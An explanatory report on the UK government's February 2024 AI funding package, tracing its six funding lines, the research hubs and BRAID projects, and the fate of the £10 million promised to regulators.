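# The UK's £100 million AI funding package of February 2024

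## What did the government announce on 6 February 2024, and what made up the £100 million?

On 6 February 2024 the UK government announced "over £100 million" for AI research and for regulators dealing with AI in their own fields. The announcement came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, then headed by Michelle Donelan in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. Most of the money went to university research hubs and about a tenth to regulators, but DSIT put the figure in a paper about regulation, its response to a consultation from the year before.

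That consultation was about a white paper, the British term for a document that sets out proposed policy. Donelan (2023) presented it to the House of Commons on 29 March 2023 in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*. DSIT then took comments for twelve weeks. It received 409 written responses, according to *UK Government publishes response to AI White Paper consultation*, a note by the law firm RPC.

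DSIT asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own remits, and the white paper did not propose a general AI law. In DSIT's consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the first three principles are that AI should be safe, secure and robust, that it should be suitably transparent and explainable, and that it should be fair. The other two are that someone should be accountable for it, under proper governance, and that people should be able to challenge an outcome AI has produced and have it put right.

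DSIT called this approach "non-statutory", meaning that no Act of Parliament obliges regulators to follow the principles, and the principles give them no new powers. The Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, revised its AI guidance to cover fairness, but that guidance rests on ordinary data protection law. In the consultation response, DSIT kept the approach non-statutory because it valued the flexibility, and postponed a decision on whether to impose a legal duty. It asked fourteen bodies, from the communications regulator Ofcom to the Bank of England, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. It had also begun to build a "central function", a team inside the ministry that monitors AI risks across the economy and coordinates the regulators. The approach depends on regulators having people who understand AI, and DSIT offered the money because it conceded that while some regulators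 had them, others were "less prepared".

The research money instead went through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body made up of seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK, which funds business innovation. The Treasury sets the research budget at a spending review, and DSIT passes much of it to UKRI. The councils and Innovate UK then hold competitions, have experts assess the bids and make grants to the winners. Ministers take no part in choosing them. When a peer asked on the afternoon of the announcement how the government had judged the sum for the hubs, Donelan replied, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), that this "was done by UKRI independently".

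### The six lines of money

DSIT and UKRI put figures on six things that day.

- £80 million came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's councils, for nine AI research hubs. Three work on the mathematics and computation that underlie AI, and six on AI for science, engineering and real-world data. In UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*, the stated aim is to let AI tackle complex problems in fields from healthcare to electronics.
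- £9 million came from the International Science Partnerships Fund, with which DSIT pays for joint research with other countries. It supports work by British and American researchers on safe, responsible and trustworthy AI, and on AI for scientific uses. EPSRC delivers it.
- £10 million came from the government, through DSIT, for regulators. They were to use it to build up their expertise and to develop practical tools, such as technical means of examining AI systems.
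- £2 million came from the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), another UKRI council, for ten six-month scoping projects on what responsible AI means in areas such as education, policing and the creative industries. The projects belong to a programme named Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID).
- £19 million came from UKRI's Technology Missions Fund for 21 projects, most of them under the lead of small technology companies, to speed up the adoption of trustworthy AI. Innovate UK delivers them through BridgeAI, its programme for helping businesses take up AI.
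- £7.6 million came from AHRC for a second phase of BRAID, with larger demonstrator projects, more fellowships and training in AI skills, to run into 2027 and 2028.

These sums cover very different periods. EPSRC is spending its £80 million on the hubs over five years, or about £16 million a year. The BRAID scoping projects lasted six months. DSIT planned to allocate the regulators' £10 million over two financial years, 2024–25 and 2025–26, according to a written answer on the website Parallel Parliament.

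### Which lines add up to "over £100 million"?

The closest thing to an official breakdown is Donelan's written statement to Parliament that day, published in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), which names four of the six funding lines. The UK government's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, includes a fifth, the trustworthy-AI projects. UKRI announced its own "£100m boost", with a different selection of funding lines.

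| Line | Hansard statement | UK government press release | UKRI announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine research hubs | £80m | £80m, within "nearly £90 million" | £80m |
| US partnership | £9m | £9m, within "nearly £90 million" | £9m |
| Regulators | £10m | £10m | not listed |
| BRAID scoping projects | £2m | £2m | £2m |
| Trustworthy-AI projects | not listed | £19m | not listed |
| BRAID second phase | not listed | not listed | £7.6m |
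| Sum of the listed lines | £101m | £120m | £98.6m |
| Total as published | over £100m | over £100m | £100m |

Only the totals in the bottom row are official. The sums above them are simple addition, as is the £127.6 million figure for all six lines combined.

Of the three sums, £101 million best fits the phrase "over £100 million", and it comes from the statement in which the minister explained the phrase to Parliament. DSIT's headline therefore most likely covered the hubs, the US partnership, the regulators and the BRAID scoping projects, and the other two lines were additional. However, UKRI said in a separate notice that day, *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, that the £19 million "forms part of" the £100 million boost, but left it out of its own list for that boost. Including it would have brought that list to £117.6 million.

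Donelan's written statement broke the "nearly £90 million" into £80 million for the hubs and £9 million for the US partnership, and announced the £2 million for BRAID "in addition". This figure has caused more confusion than the total. Many readers think it includes BRAID or the trustworthy-AI projects. Including BRAID is plausible from the numbers alone, since the hubs and both BRAID lines add up to £89.6 million. The Independent assigned the whole £90 million to the hubs. The Comms Business headline *Regulators given £100m in AI support* was the least accurate, though the article correctly gives the regulators' share as £10 million, which was about a tenth of the £101 million, or 8% of the £127.6 million.

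In a letter of 17 April 2024 to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, Donelan (2024) instead referred to "£85 million announced in February 2024" for the nine hubs. She did not explain the extra £5 million, and no combination of the other lines in the package adds up to it. It may be a later adjustment to the grants or a mistake. The £80 million figure is safer, because DSIT and EPSRC both used it on the day of the announcement and it matches the budgets of the competitions from which the hubs came.

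### How much of the money was new?

Those competitions also show that most of the funding predated the announcement. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* described the sum as "£100m of existing funding" without giving a basis for the description. The funders' own records support it for most of the money.

EPSRC had run two competitions for the hubs. UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* offered up to £20 million for the three mathematical hubs, and its *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* offered up to £60 million for the other six. Together, these make up the £80 million for the nine hubs. Full bids were due on 8 June 2023, eight months before the announcement, and only applicants who had passed a first round could submit one. EPSRC's May 2023 shortlist for the mathematical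 hubs, *Mathematical and Computational Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes the three eventual winners, Paul Fearnhead, Michael Bronstein and Sidharth Jaggi. PoliticsHome reported that the hubs had no timeline yet, but both calls required them to start by 1 February 2024, five days before ministers announced them.

The £19 million dates back even further, to *Accelerating trustworthy AI*, an Innovate UK competition that opened on 12 December 2022. The agency planned to spend up to £21 million in two phases, with £2 million set aside for the first. That left £19 million for the second, the amount DSIT announced fourteen months later. In 2022, the plan still needed approval from the Treasury and the business department, which then held the science budget. The money came out of £250 million for "technology missions" in AI, quantum technology and engineering biology, which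 the government had announced in March 2023, as Hansard records. DSIT acknowledged this link in the consultation response and called the £250 million a "previous commitment". Freeman (2023) traced the £250 million to the research settlement in the 2021 Spending Review in *Technology*, a written answer he gave as a DSIT minister.

So £99 million of the £127.6 million, more than three-quarters, went to the winners of competitions that had opened well before the consultation response. The £9 million for the US partnership also came from an older fund, which the science minister had announced on 14 December 2022, according to UKRI's *International Science Partnerships Fund*. On 6 February the public mainly learned who would get this money, or which country the UK would work with.

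The two BRAID lines are harder to classify as new or existing money. They extended a programme that AHRC already had, and UKRI wrote that the council was "confirming" the £7.6 million, but neither UKRI nor DSIT indicated when the money had entered AHRC's budget. The £10 million for regulators is the most likely to be new. DSIT presented it as a new commitment that did not come from an earlier competition, and had yet to work out with the regulators how to spend it. DSIT did not explain whether the Treasury had added £10 million to its budget or whether it had taken the money from its existing budget.

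Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in UKRI's announcement that the investment was "only possible as a result of our pro-innovation approach to AI". The timing casts doubt on his claim and limits what the announcement can show about regulation policy. Innovate UK opened its competition more than three months before the white paper came out, and EPSRC had drawn up its shortlist while the consultation on the white paper was still running.

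### The other £100 million

The package is easy to confuse with a separate £100 million for the AI Safety Institute, the DSIT body that tests advanced AI models and has since become the AI Security Institute. In its press release, the UK government wrote that the new measures "sit alongside" that money, none of which is in the package's six lines. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, another ministerial written answer (Scully, 2023), the government announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023 as initial funding for a "foundation model taskforce". Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce became the institute in November 2023.

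The government's other AI spending included £100 million for BridgeAI, the programme that delivers the trustworthy-AI projects, which Scully listed, and another £100 million for the use of AI in healthcare, which Donelan described to the Communications and Digital Committee. For regulation, the relevant comparison is with the institute. The government had set aside ten times as much for testing the most advanced models as it now offered to all the regulators who were to apply the five principles to all other AI.

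## Who received the research money, and what was it for?

EPSRC's £80 million went to nine research hubs led by eight universities. Each hub is a network of researchers at several universities, with one director (one hub has two). Some are large, such as the edge AI hub at Newcastle, which has eleven partner universities. The descriptions of the nine hubs below come from UKRI and from *EPSRC AI hubs*, by the Erlangen AI Hub at Oxford.

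| Group | Hub | Lead university | Director | Research aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | ProbAI | Lancaster | Paul Fearnhead | Build probability and measures of uncertainty into AI methods |
| Foundations | INFORMED-AI | Bristol | Sidharth Jaggi | Use information theory to make networks of AI systems more reliable and private |
| Foundations | Erlangen AI Hub | Oxford | Michael Bronstein | Improve AI methods with geometry, topology and probability |
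| Applications | CHAI | Edinburgh | Sotirios Tsaftaris | Find cause and effect in health data, to predict outcomes and personalise treatment |
| Applications | APRIL | Edinburgh | Themis Prodromakis | Speed up the design of electronic materials, microchips and systems |
| Applications | AI4CI | Bristol | Seth Bullock | Use live data from many people and devices to guide individuals and public agencies |
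| Applications | AIchemy | Liverpool and Imperial | Andrew Cooper and Kim Jelfs | Discover chemicals with AI and laboratory robots |
| Applications | AI Hub in Generative Models | UCL | David Barber | Make generative models more customisable, reliable and trustworthy |
| Applications | National Edge AI Hub | Newcastle | Rajiv Ranjan | Protect AI that runs close to the source of its data from cyber attacks |

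The competition for the six applied hubs had two streams. EPSRC's *Artificial Intelligence Hubs for Real Data* (2023) lists the shortlist for one stream, which included AI4CI, CHAI, the generative and edge AI hubs, and a transport hub that did not win. The science and engineering shortlist included APRIL and a bid on managing buildings in megacities (EPSRC, 2023). EPSRC first considered funding up to four mathematical hubs, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2022).

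### How large were the grants?

The lead universities announced larger sums than EPSRC can have paid. In *Edinburgh secures £24 million boost for AI innovation*, the University of Edinburgh reported £12 million "each from the EPSRC" for its two hubs. In *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative*, the University of Bristol reported a total of £21 million for its two hubs, AI4CI and INFORMED-AI. FEL, a financial technology group at Bristol, gave AI4CI's share as £12 million in *Funding award (£12m EPSRC AI Hub - AI4CI)* (2024), which leaves £9 million for INFORMED-AI.

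These figures add up to more than £80 million. If EPSRC had given each of the six applied hubs £12 million, only £8 million would have remained for the three mathematical hubs. The minimum grant for each mathematical hub was £6 million, according to a University of Cambridge funding notice.

The likely explanation is an accounting convention. Research councils usually pay 80% of a project's "full economic cost", which includes overheads such as buildings and the time of permanent staff, and universities pay the rest. UKRI capped the full cost of an applied hub at £12 million, so EPSRC would pay £9.6 million towards a hub at that limit. INFORMED-AI fits the same pattern, since a £9 million grant would have exceeded the £8 million ceiling for mathematical hubs, but 80% of £9 million is £7.2 million, which is below it. FEL also expected AI4CI to fund a PhD student, which the call did not allow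 hub grants to cover.

On this reading, EPSRC is paying about £19 million for Edinburgh's two hubs and £17 million for Bristol's, and the universities' own figures should not be compared with the £80 million. The lead universities also share the money with their partners. Imperial College London's *CHAI* gives that hub's dates as 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2029.

### Cause and effect in CHAI, uncertainty in ProbAI

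Most medical AI looks for patterns. A program can learn from thousands of images which ones show a tumour, but not whether a certain drug or operation would help a patient with a particular medical history. King's College London's *King's part of £80 million boost in AI research* (2024) describes this gap as CHAI's subject.

That second question is hard to answer from health records because doctors do not assign treatments at random. In an invented example, a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter, and doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients. Of 1,000 severely ill patients, 900 get the drug and 270 of them die (30%), compared with 40 of the 100 who go without (40%). Of 1,000 mildly ill patients, 100 get the drug and 3 of them die (3%), compared with 36 of the other 900 (4%). Although the drug helps both groups, 273 of the 1,000 treated patients die overall, compared with 76 of the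 1,000 untreated, so a program that merely looked for patterns would associate the drug with a higher risk of death.

A researcher can correct for this by comparing patients who were equally ill, but the records often show how ill patients were only roughly or not at all. The correction then fails without any sign of it in the data. Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign the drug at random, but they are expensive and often leave out frail patients and those with several illnesses. CHAI's research themes include better ways to combine trials with observational data when suggesting treatments, and methods for choosing a series of treatments over time (CHAI Hub, 2025).

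ProbAI works on the problem that AI systems often give answers with too much or too little confidence. A program that classifies a scan usually gives a score with its answer. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if about nine in ten of the answers with that score are correct. Neural networks' scores often don't meet this condition, especially on data unlike the data the networks learned from.

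The standard probabilistic remedy is to average the predictions of all the settings of a model's internal numbers that fit its training data, rather than pick one, because many fit about equally well. Settings that fit better get more weight, and where the settings disagree, the final prediction is less certain. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a model with billions of internal numbers, so researchers look for approximations that are quick enough to use and still give a fair measure of the uncertainty. A hospital could use such a measure to send doubtful scans to a radiologist.

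### How far do the hubs bear on safety?

Of the nine hubs, ProbAI is probably the most useful to a regulator, because it is hard to judge whether a system is safe to rely on without knowing how often its confident answers are wrong. INFORMED-AI and the Newcastle hub also work on safety fairly directly. The Bristol researchers at INFORMED-AI study whether several AI systems do better together than one alone, and how to protect such a network from malicious bots. The Newcastle researchers study what happens to an AI system when an attacker corrupts the data that reaches it. That work bears on the first of the five principles, safety, security and robustness.

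CHAI and the UCL hub both aim to develop AI that people can trust, mainly so that hospitals and companies will use more of it, though Imperial lists regulatory bodies among CHAI's partners. The Oxford hub's work is the furthest from practical use. The University of Oxford expects advances from fields of mathematics that AI researchers have explored little. The hub's name refers to the mathematician Felix Klein's 1872 programme, which classified geometries by their symmetries.

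APRIL, AIchemy and AI4CI are mainly about using AI more widely. APRIL's researchers want to bring to market tools that raise productivity in the electronics industry. One idea at AI4CI is software that finds trends in the experiences of people with diabetes and warns a patient before an acute episode. The software has to meet privacy and fairness conditions.

This balance follows from the terms of the competition. EPSRC asked the applied hubs to "accelerate AI adoption". Its list of the people they should involve includes policymakers, businesses and charities, but not regulators.

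The hubs still have more than two years to run, and their 2025 news is more about plans and new grants than findings. In June, CHAI described its themes mostly as goals. In July, AI4CI announced the first awards from a £1 million fund for quick projects, including one for a model of the cryptocurrency economy (*Rapid Response Funded Projects*, 2025).

### BRAID's ten scoping projects

Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor direct BRAID, AHRC's responsible AI programme, at the University of Edinburgh, in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. The ten scoping projects began on 1 February 2024. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, last updated in October 2026, gives their cost as £2.2 million, slightly more than the £2 million announced.

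Half of the ten dealt with culture and creative work:

- Bournemouth University looked at collaboration between people and AI in making media.
- The University of Nottingham asked what responsibility means when AI is part of creative work.
- The University of Sheffield and the Royal Armouries studied how a museum can use AI to present colonial collections without repeating their biases.
- The University of Glasgow worked on AI in libraries that hold Indigenous knowledge, with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in mind.
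- Queen Mary University of London led CREAATIF, on the effects of generative AI on creative workers.

The other five projects were more varied. An Edinburgh team asked secondary school pupils what generative AI in schools should look like, and one at Warwick studied how people encounter driverless vehicles and surveillance in the street. A second Sheffield project worked with four organisations on shared principles for managing AI. The Alan Turing Institute built a tool to help developers of "digital twins" (computer models of real objects or systems) show that they have dealt with ethical problems. Northumbria University studied ethical review in the police.

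#### The police ethics committee

Northumbria University studied the data ethics committee of West Midlands Police, which has advised the force since 2019 on tools such as a system for predicting reoffending. The committee has no budget or powers of its own. The chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner decide which projects go ahead.

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) drew on 26 interviews and the committee's papers and minutes. It found that the committee influenced the force's AI work, often indirectly. Data scientists began to anticipate the committee's objections, and senior officers took what they had learned to other posts.

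The minutes did not make clear how often the force had followed the committee's advice. The committee had no set process for reviewing tools already in use, so members knew little about their effects. Some interviewees thought that members talked too much about privacy and discrimination and too little about other rights, such as the right to a fair trial. Some police representatives complained that the committee strayed into operational decisions that belonged to the chief constable. Several members replied, in effect, that they could not judge a tool without considering how officers would use it.

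The researchers also suggested showing officers how certain a prediction is, so that they rely on it less blindly. This is a practical use for the kind of measure ProbAI is working on.

Marion Oswald, who led the study, has chaired the committee since it began, as the report discloses. The study's favourable findings therefore call for some caution, especially as few members of the community agreed to an interview. Its critical findings are harder to dismiss, since she had no obvious interest in making them. In the committee's response to the white paper, Oswald (2023) had already asked the government for a regular process to pass the lessons of such reviews on to regulators and others.

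The committee has continued its work under a broader name. The West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* covers subjects including large language models, predictive tools and policing strategies. Policing strategies are close to an area that some officers had wanted the committee to stay out of.

#### Creative workers and generative AI

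CREAATIF lasted well beyond the six months of a scoping project. Throughout 2024 its researchers ran workshops and surveys with 335 creative workers, mostly to learn how generative AI was affecting freelancers. They worked with the unions Equity, Bectu, the Musicians' Union and the Society of Authors. The final report came out on 4 June 2025, according to Bectu (2025).

Queen Mary University of London's *Survey Key Findings* reports that 73% of respondents believed generative AI was changing the quality of work in the creative industries. Many said they were now reviewing AI output instead of making original work, and earning less for it. Freelancers reported less security and lower earnings, women reported greater losses than men, and translation was among the worst-affected fields, according to the university's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*.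 Many participants also said that AI had made them more productive. They were more pessimistic about the future than about their experience so far.

These are workers' own accounts, and recruiting with unions' help may attract people who already have a grievance. The survey is therefore better evidence of the kinds of harm that occur than of how common they are.

CREAATIF's *Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures* makes seven main recommendations, several of which concern regulators. It calls on them to make AI companies disclose their training data, to penalise the unauthorised use of protected works, and to test new arrangements in supervised trials, or "sandboxes". It also asks for changes in the law to protect freelancers, which regulators could not make under their existing powers.

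### What has the second phase of BRAID paid for?

The clearest results of the £7.6 million are three demonstrator projects. AHRC opened the competition for them in April 2024 and funded them for three years from January 2025. According to Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects*, they deal with live music, AI in the making and archiving of art, and the environmental effects of AI.

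In the music project, Royal Holloway and its partners are building tools to help musicians find audiences in new places. Nottingham leads the art project, which includes work with disabled dancers because motion-capture systems are often designed for a standard body. Bath Spa University leads the third project, on better ways to measure AI's environmental impact. None of the three covers policing or schools, although DSIT had named both fields when it announced the scoping projects.

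UKRI also counts 25 BRAID fellowships, in which researchers work on a current problem with a partner such as Microsoft or the BBC. Topics have included copyright and the effect of generative AI on novels, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*. The programme already had fellows before February 2024, so the £7.6 million probably did not pay for all 25. Goldsmiths puts BRAID's total at £15.9 million, and UKRI now gives its end date as May 2029.

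The programme has also produced work on policy. In February 2025 a group of BRAID researchers (2025) responded on their own behalf to the government's consultation on copyright and AI. In June BRAID published *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025), a history of the field. One of the seven lessons BRAID drew from it was that narrowly technical approaches to responsible AI do not work.

### The company projects and the US partnership

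The 21 trustworthy-AI projects received about £900,000 each on average. The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* records that these projects followed a first round of 42 feasibility studies. UKRI expected the second round to support more than 116 businesses and research organisations.

Judging by their titles, about a third of the projects are tools for checking AI. Aival's tool lets hospital staff test commercial radiology software at their own sites, and RAIQC's project covers evaluating medical imaging AI before it goes on sale and monitoring it afterwards. Newton's Tree is building a monitoring service, and Holistic AI is building a system for managing AI risks in insurance. Most of the rest are products that use AI and are meant to be trustworthy, such as Visualist's assistant for interior designers, Direk's energy-saving software and Algomo's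 customer service system, whose developers are trying to reduce false answers.

UKRI published the names of all 21 lead companies and their projects, but no public account of the results is easy to find. This is a serious gap because the money was meant to speed up the adoption of trustworthy AI, and people outside the programme cannot readily tell which tools reached the market or whether customers trusted them.

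Even less is public about the £9 million for work with the United States. UKRI announced the themes, but no list of the projects or their leaders is easy to find. Seven British-American projects that BRAID funded in 2025 belong to a different scheme, which AHRC runs with the US National Endowment for the Humanities. According to UKRI, the British side of each could cost up to £150,000, of which AHRC pays 80%. AHRC would therefore pay at most £840,000 for all seven, far less than the £9 million.

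### Did UKRI connect its researchers with regulators?

The consultation response contained one promise that could have tied the research money to the regulators' work, which was that UKRI would improve the links between regulators and the "skills, expertise, and activities" that its AI funding supports. DSIT named Responsible AI UK, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems hub, UKRI's doctoral training centres and the Alan Turing Institute as examples. It did not name the nine new hubs or BRAID, and it gave no budget, deadline or measure of success.

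Some links of this kind exist. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate and one of the fourteen bodies DSIT asked for AI plans, has been a partner in the BRAID fellowships. In 2025 the British Academy and BRAID awarded seven more fellowships to support policy and regulatory work in government departments and agencies, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*.

The most concrete product came from outside the £100 million package. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a £31 million consortium led by the University of Southampton, supports a project on AI in law enforcement. The project's researchers wrote a checklist for responsible AI with the National Police Chiefs' Council. According to RAi UK's *PROBabLE Futures*, the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, published the checklist, and it went to every UK force. The college is not one of the fourteen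 bodies.

These individual projects and fellowships reached only some of the organisations that have to apply the five principles. It is also hard to tell whether UKRI's commitment led to them, since it had no target. BRAID had set out to connect researchers with regulators from its start, more than a year before the commitment.

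## What was the £10 million for regulators meant to do, and what became of it?

The £10 million was the direct help for regulators, because UKRI's promise to connect them with researchers had no budget. In the consultation response, DSIT said regulators would use the money to research how AI affects the fields they oversee, and to make or adapt practical tools for dealing with its risks and opportunities, working together where their remits meet. One such tool might be a test of whether recruitment software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. DSIT especially wanted the fund to help regulators with "less mature AI expertise".

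Regulators had asked for something like this. More than a quarter of those that answered DSIT's question about support said more AI expertise would help them apply the five principles. Some also wanted more staff and money, partly to find out where and how companies in their fields were using AI.

### Why did DSIT drop the pool of experts?

The white paper had instead proposed a central pool of AI experts to support all the regulators. DSIT asked in the consultation whether this would be the most effective way to fill the gaps, and most respondents said it would. They wanted the pool to include AI engineers, people who knew how particular sectors are regulated, industry specialists and members of civil society.

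There is a good case for a pool because AI specialists are scarce and expensive, and a small regulator may need one for only a few weeks a year. Sharing them would stop regulators from competing for the same people. It would also help with problems that are not clearly any one regulator's responsibility, which regulators had raised with DSIT.

DSIT nevertheless dropped the idea, saying regulators had told it that they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields, and support that respected their independence. Both reasons have some merit. An engineer on loan who can test a chatbot may not know how a medical device or a nuclear plant fails, and takes their expertise with them when the loan ends. As for independence, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law against government departments, including DSIT, so it would be awkward for the office to borrow DSIT's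 experts to examine a government system.

But these are arguments against a pool inside a ministry, and regulators could have run one themselves. They could have done so, for instance, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), where the competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct regulators already work together. DSIT also did not say how many regulators had objected.

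The government also had no replacement ready. In February 2024 it committed only to designing a "delivery model" with the regulators over the following months. It was considering more flexible pay so that regulators could compete for specialists. More flexible pay might have mattered more than the fund, because a regulator can't easily use a two-year grant to offer a permanent job.

### From the £10 million to the AI Capability Fund

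That spring, a parliamentarian asked how much of the £10 million DSIT had allocated. The answer, published on Parallel Parliament, contained no figure. DSIT was still designing the mechanism and expected to launch the fund in the summer. Sunak then called an election for 4 July 2024. Labour won, and Peter Kyle replaced Donelan at DSIT.

In January 2025, Matt Clifford, whom the new government had commissioned to write a plan for AI, recommended that it commit to funding regulators' AI capabilities, and wrote that some gaps in those capabilities were urgent. The government agreed in its response, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), but did not offer a sum. The department responsible for each regulator would find out what that regulator needed, and DSIT would then assess the findings with the Treasury's support before the 2025 Spending Review.

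This differed from a single fund run by DSIT. The government also did not mention the £10 million in its answer to Clifford's recommendation, although the fund should have opened about six months earlier under the original timetable. The omission suggests, but does not prove, that the fund had not opened.

The first identifiable grants came in September 2025. On the 3rd, Kyle announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. A day later the DRCF (2025) announced that it had received £800,000 from the AI Capability Fund for a digital library. The fund belongs to the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO), which the Labour government set up in October 2024 to help regulators update their rules and speed up approvals.

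By 21 October, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) had put the fund at "up to £3.6 million" in its first-year report, which did not explain the increase. The September press release named projects at three regulators but not the DRCF's library. If the £2.7 million left out the DRCF's grant, the two total £3.5 million, close to the October figure.

### Is it the same money?

The timing of the AI Capability Fund fits the plan for the £10 million. DSIT had planned to allocate the money over 2024–25 and 2025–26, and the fund's awards came halfway through the second year. The RIO expected the projects to finish in spring 2026, around the end of that financial year. Both the £10 million and the AI Capability Fund came from DSIT and were for regulators' AI capabilities.

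The official descriptions, however, suggest that the fund was separate from the £10 million. The Regulatory Innovation Office called its fund "new" and did not mention the £10 million. In January 2026, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on Clifford's plan, described the fund as part of "additional funding for regulators", also without mentioning the earlier promise. These descriptions are weak evidence, because a new government has a reason to present inherited money as its own. But they are also what one would expect if Labour had cancelled the £10 million and later found a smaller sum elsewhere.

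These documents do not show whether the AI Capability Fund came out of the £10 million, or how much of the £10 million DSIT spent. If the fund did come out of it, the awards account for at most 36% of the promised money, leaving at least £6.4 million unexplained. If it did not, none of the £10 million can be traced to a regulator through these documents. A ministerial answer giving the spending for each of the two years would settle this.

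In the same progress report, DSIT listed £8.9 million from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund next to the £3.6 million. Together they come to £12.5 million, more than the original promise, but not all of the Pioneer Fund money should be counted as help for regulators with AI. The fund predates the £10 million and is also open to local authorities, and its latest projects include reusing disused tunnels in London and licensing street robots in Milton Keynes.

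### What did the 2025 awards pay for?

The Regulatory Innovation Office listed projects at six organisations under the AI Capability Fund. The table's last column is a judgement based on the Office's short descriptions.

| Recipient | Project | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ofgem (energy) | An AI tool to speed up approvals of energy infrastructure | AI in the regulator's own work |
| Civil Aviation Authority | AI analysis of air accident reports; AI assistants and simulators to help approve drones | AI in the regulator's own work |
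| DRCF | A prototype library of digital policy and regulations | Guidance for businesses |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Groundwork for real-world tests of AI data protection technologies | Oversight of AI |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | A sandbox for AI in nuclear installations | Oversight of AI |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Research on rules for self-driving vehicles in ports, airports and factories | Oversight of AI |

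In 2024 the £10 million was mainly meant to help regulators deal with other people's AI, and about half of these projects do that. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, planned to share what it learned with other safety regulators, the kind of collaboration DSIT had asked for. But at Ofgem and the Civil Aviation Authority, the AI is mainly a tool for the regulator's staff. Approving a power line faster may be valuable, but it does not help Ofgem judge whether an energy company's AI is safe or fair.

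The stated aim had also changed. DSIT's 2024 description of the money featured risk prominently, alongside opportunities. In September 2025 the UK government mentioned risk little when describing the money, and wanted regulators to "speed up the commercialisation of transformative technologies". This was a change of emphasis, since the 2024 policy was already "pro-innovation" and regulators who use AI may come to understand it better.

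At the same event, Kyle announced £11 million for new AI assurance tools, which independent experts can use to check that AI systems are trustworthy. This was about four times the sum for regulators. These tools are closer to the ones DSIT described in 2024, but the money is for building up a private assurance industry.

DSIT had also wanted to favour less prepared regulators, but several recipients were organisations it had cited in 2024 as examples of progress, including the Information Commissioner's Office and, through the DRCF, the Competition and Markets Authority. The RIO named no award from the fund to eight of the fourteen regulators that DSIT had asked for AI plans, among them the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Ofsted and the exams regulator Ofqual. The Office for Nuclear Regulation described its award as the result of a "successful bid", and competitive bidding of this kind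 tends to favour organisations that already have people who can design an AI project.

Some health regulators also received RIO money. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, is testing AI tools that help its experts assess clinical trials, and the Care Quality Commission is trying out voice technology in its inspections. The RIO did not say whether these grants came from the AI Capability Fund or the Pioneer Fund.

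The RIO's report came out seven weeks after the awards, too early to include results. The RIO planned a hackathon with IBM for spring 2026, when the projects were due to end, where regulators and experts would design more AI tools for approvals. DSIT's progress report of January 2026 contained neither results nor plans for a second round.

### Was £10 million enough?

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinises DSIT, called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May. The MPs were worried about the regulators' capacity as well as their powers. Ofcom, for instance, had to work out its response to AI while also putting the Online Safety Act into effect. The criticism was cross-party. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, a Conservative former business secretary,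 also described the regulators as "under-resourced" compared with AI developers, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman* (2024).

The committee supported its verdict with a calculation, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. If the fourteen regulators shared the £10 million equally, each would get about £714,000. The committee put this at 0.0085% of Microsoft's UK turnover in the year to June 2023. That implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion, of which the whole £10 million would be about 0.12%. DSIT meant to allocate the money over two years, so the yearly proportions are half as large.

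A company's turnover is a poor guide to how much money a regulator needs. Microsoft's includes sales of office software and games consoles, most of which raise no question for an AI regulator. A regulator's costs depend on how many products and complaints it has to examine. Regulators also have ordinary budgets, which the £10 million added to, and DSIT did not intend to divide it equally. The comparison is more useful for showing that, in a dispute, a company of Microsoft's size can hire far more lawyers and engineers than the regulator investigating it.

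The £10 million, shared among regulators, was small compared with what the government has paid for similar work. The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) records that the Department for Transport gave an extra £16 million in April 2025 for the Civil Aviation Authority's work on drones. That is more for one regulator and one technology than DSIT had offered all the regulators for AI. The RIO provided £3 million to help the Food Standards Agency assess a narrow group of new foods, such as meat grown from cells. The DRCF's prototype library cost more than each regulator would have received if the £10 million had been split equally.

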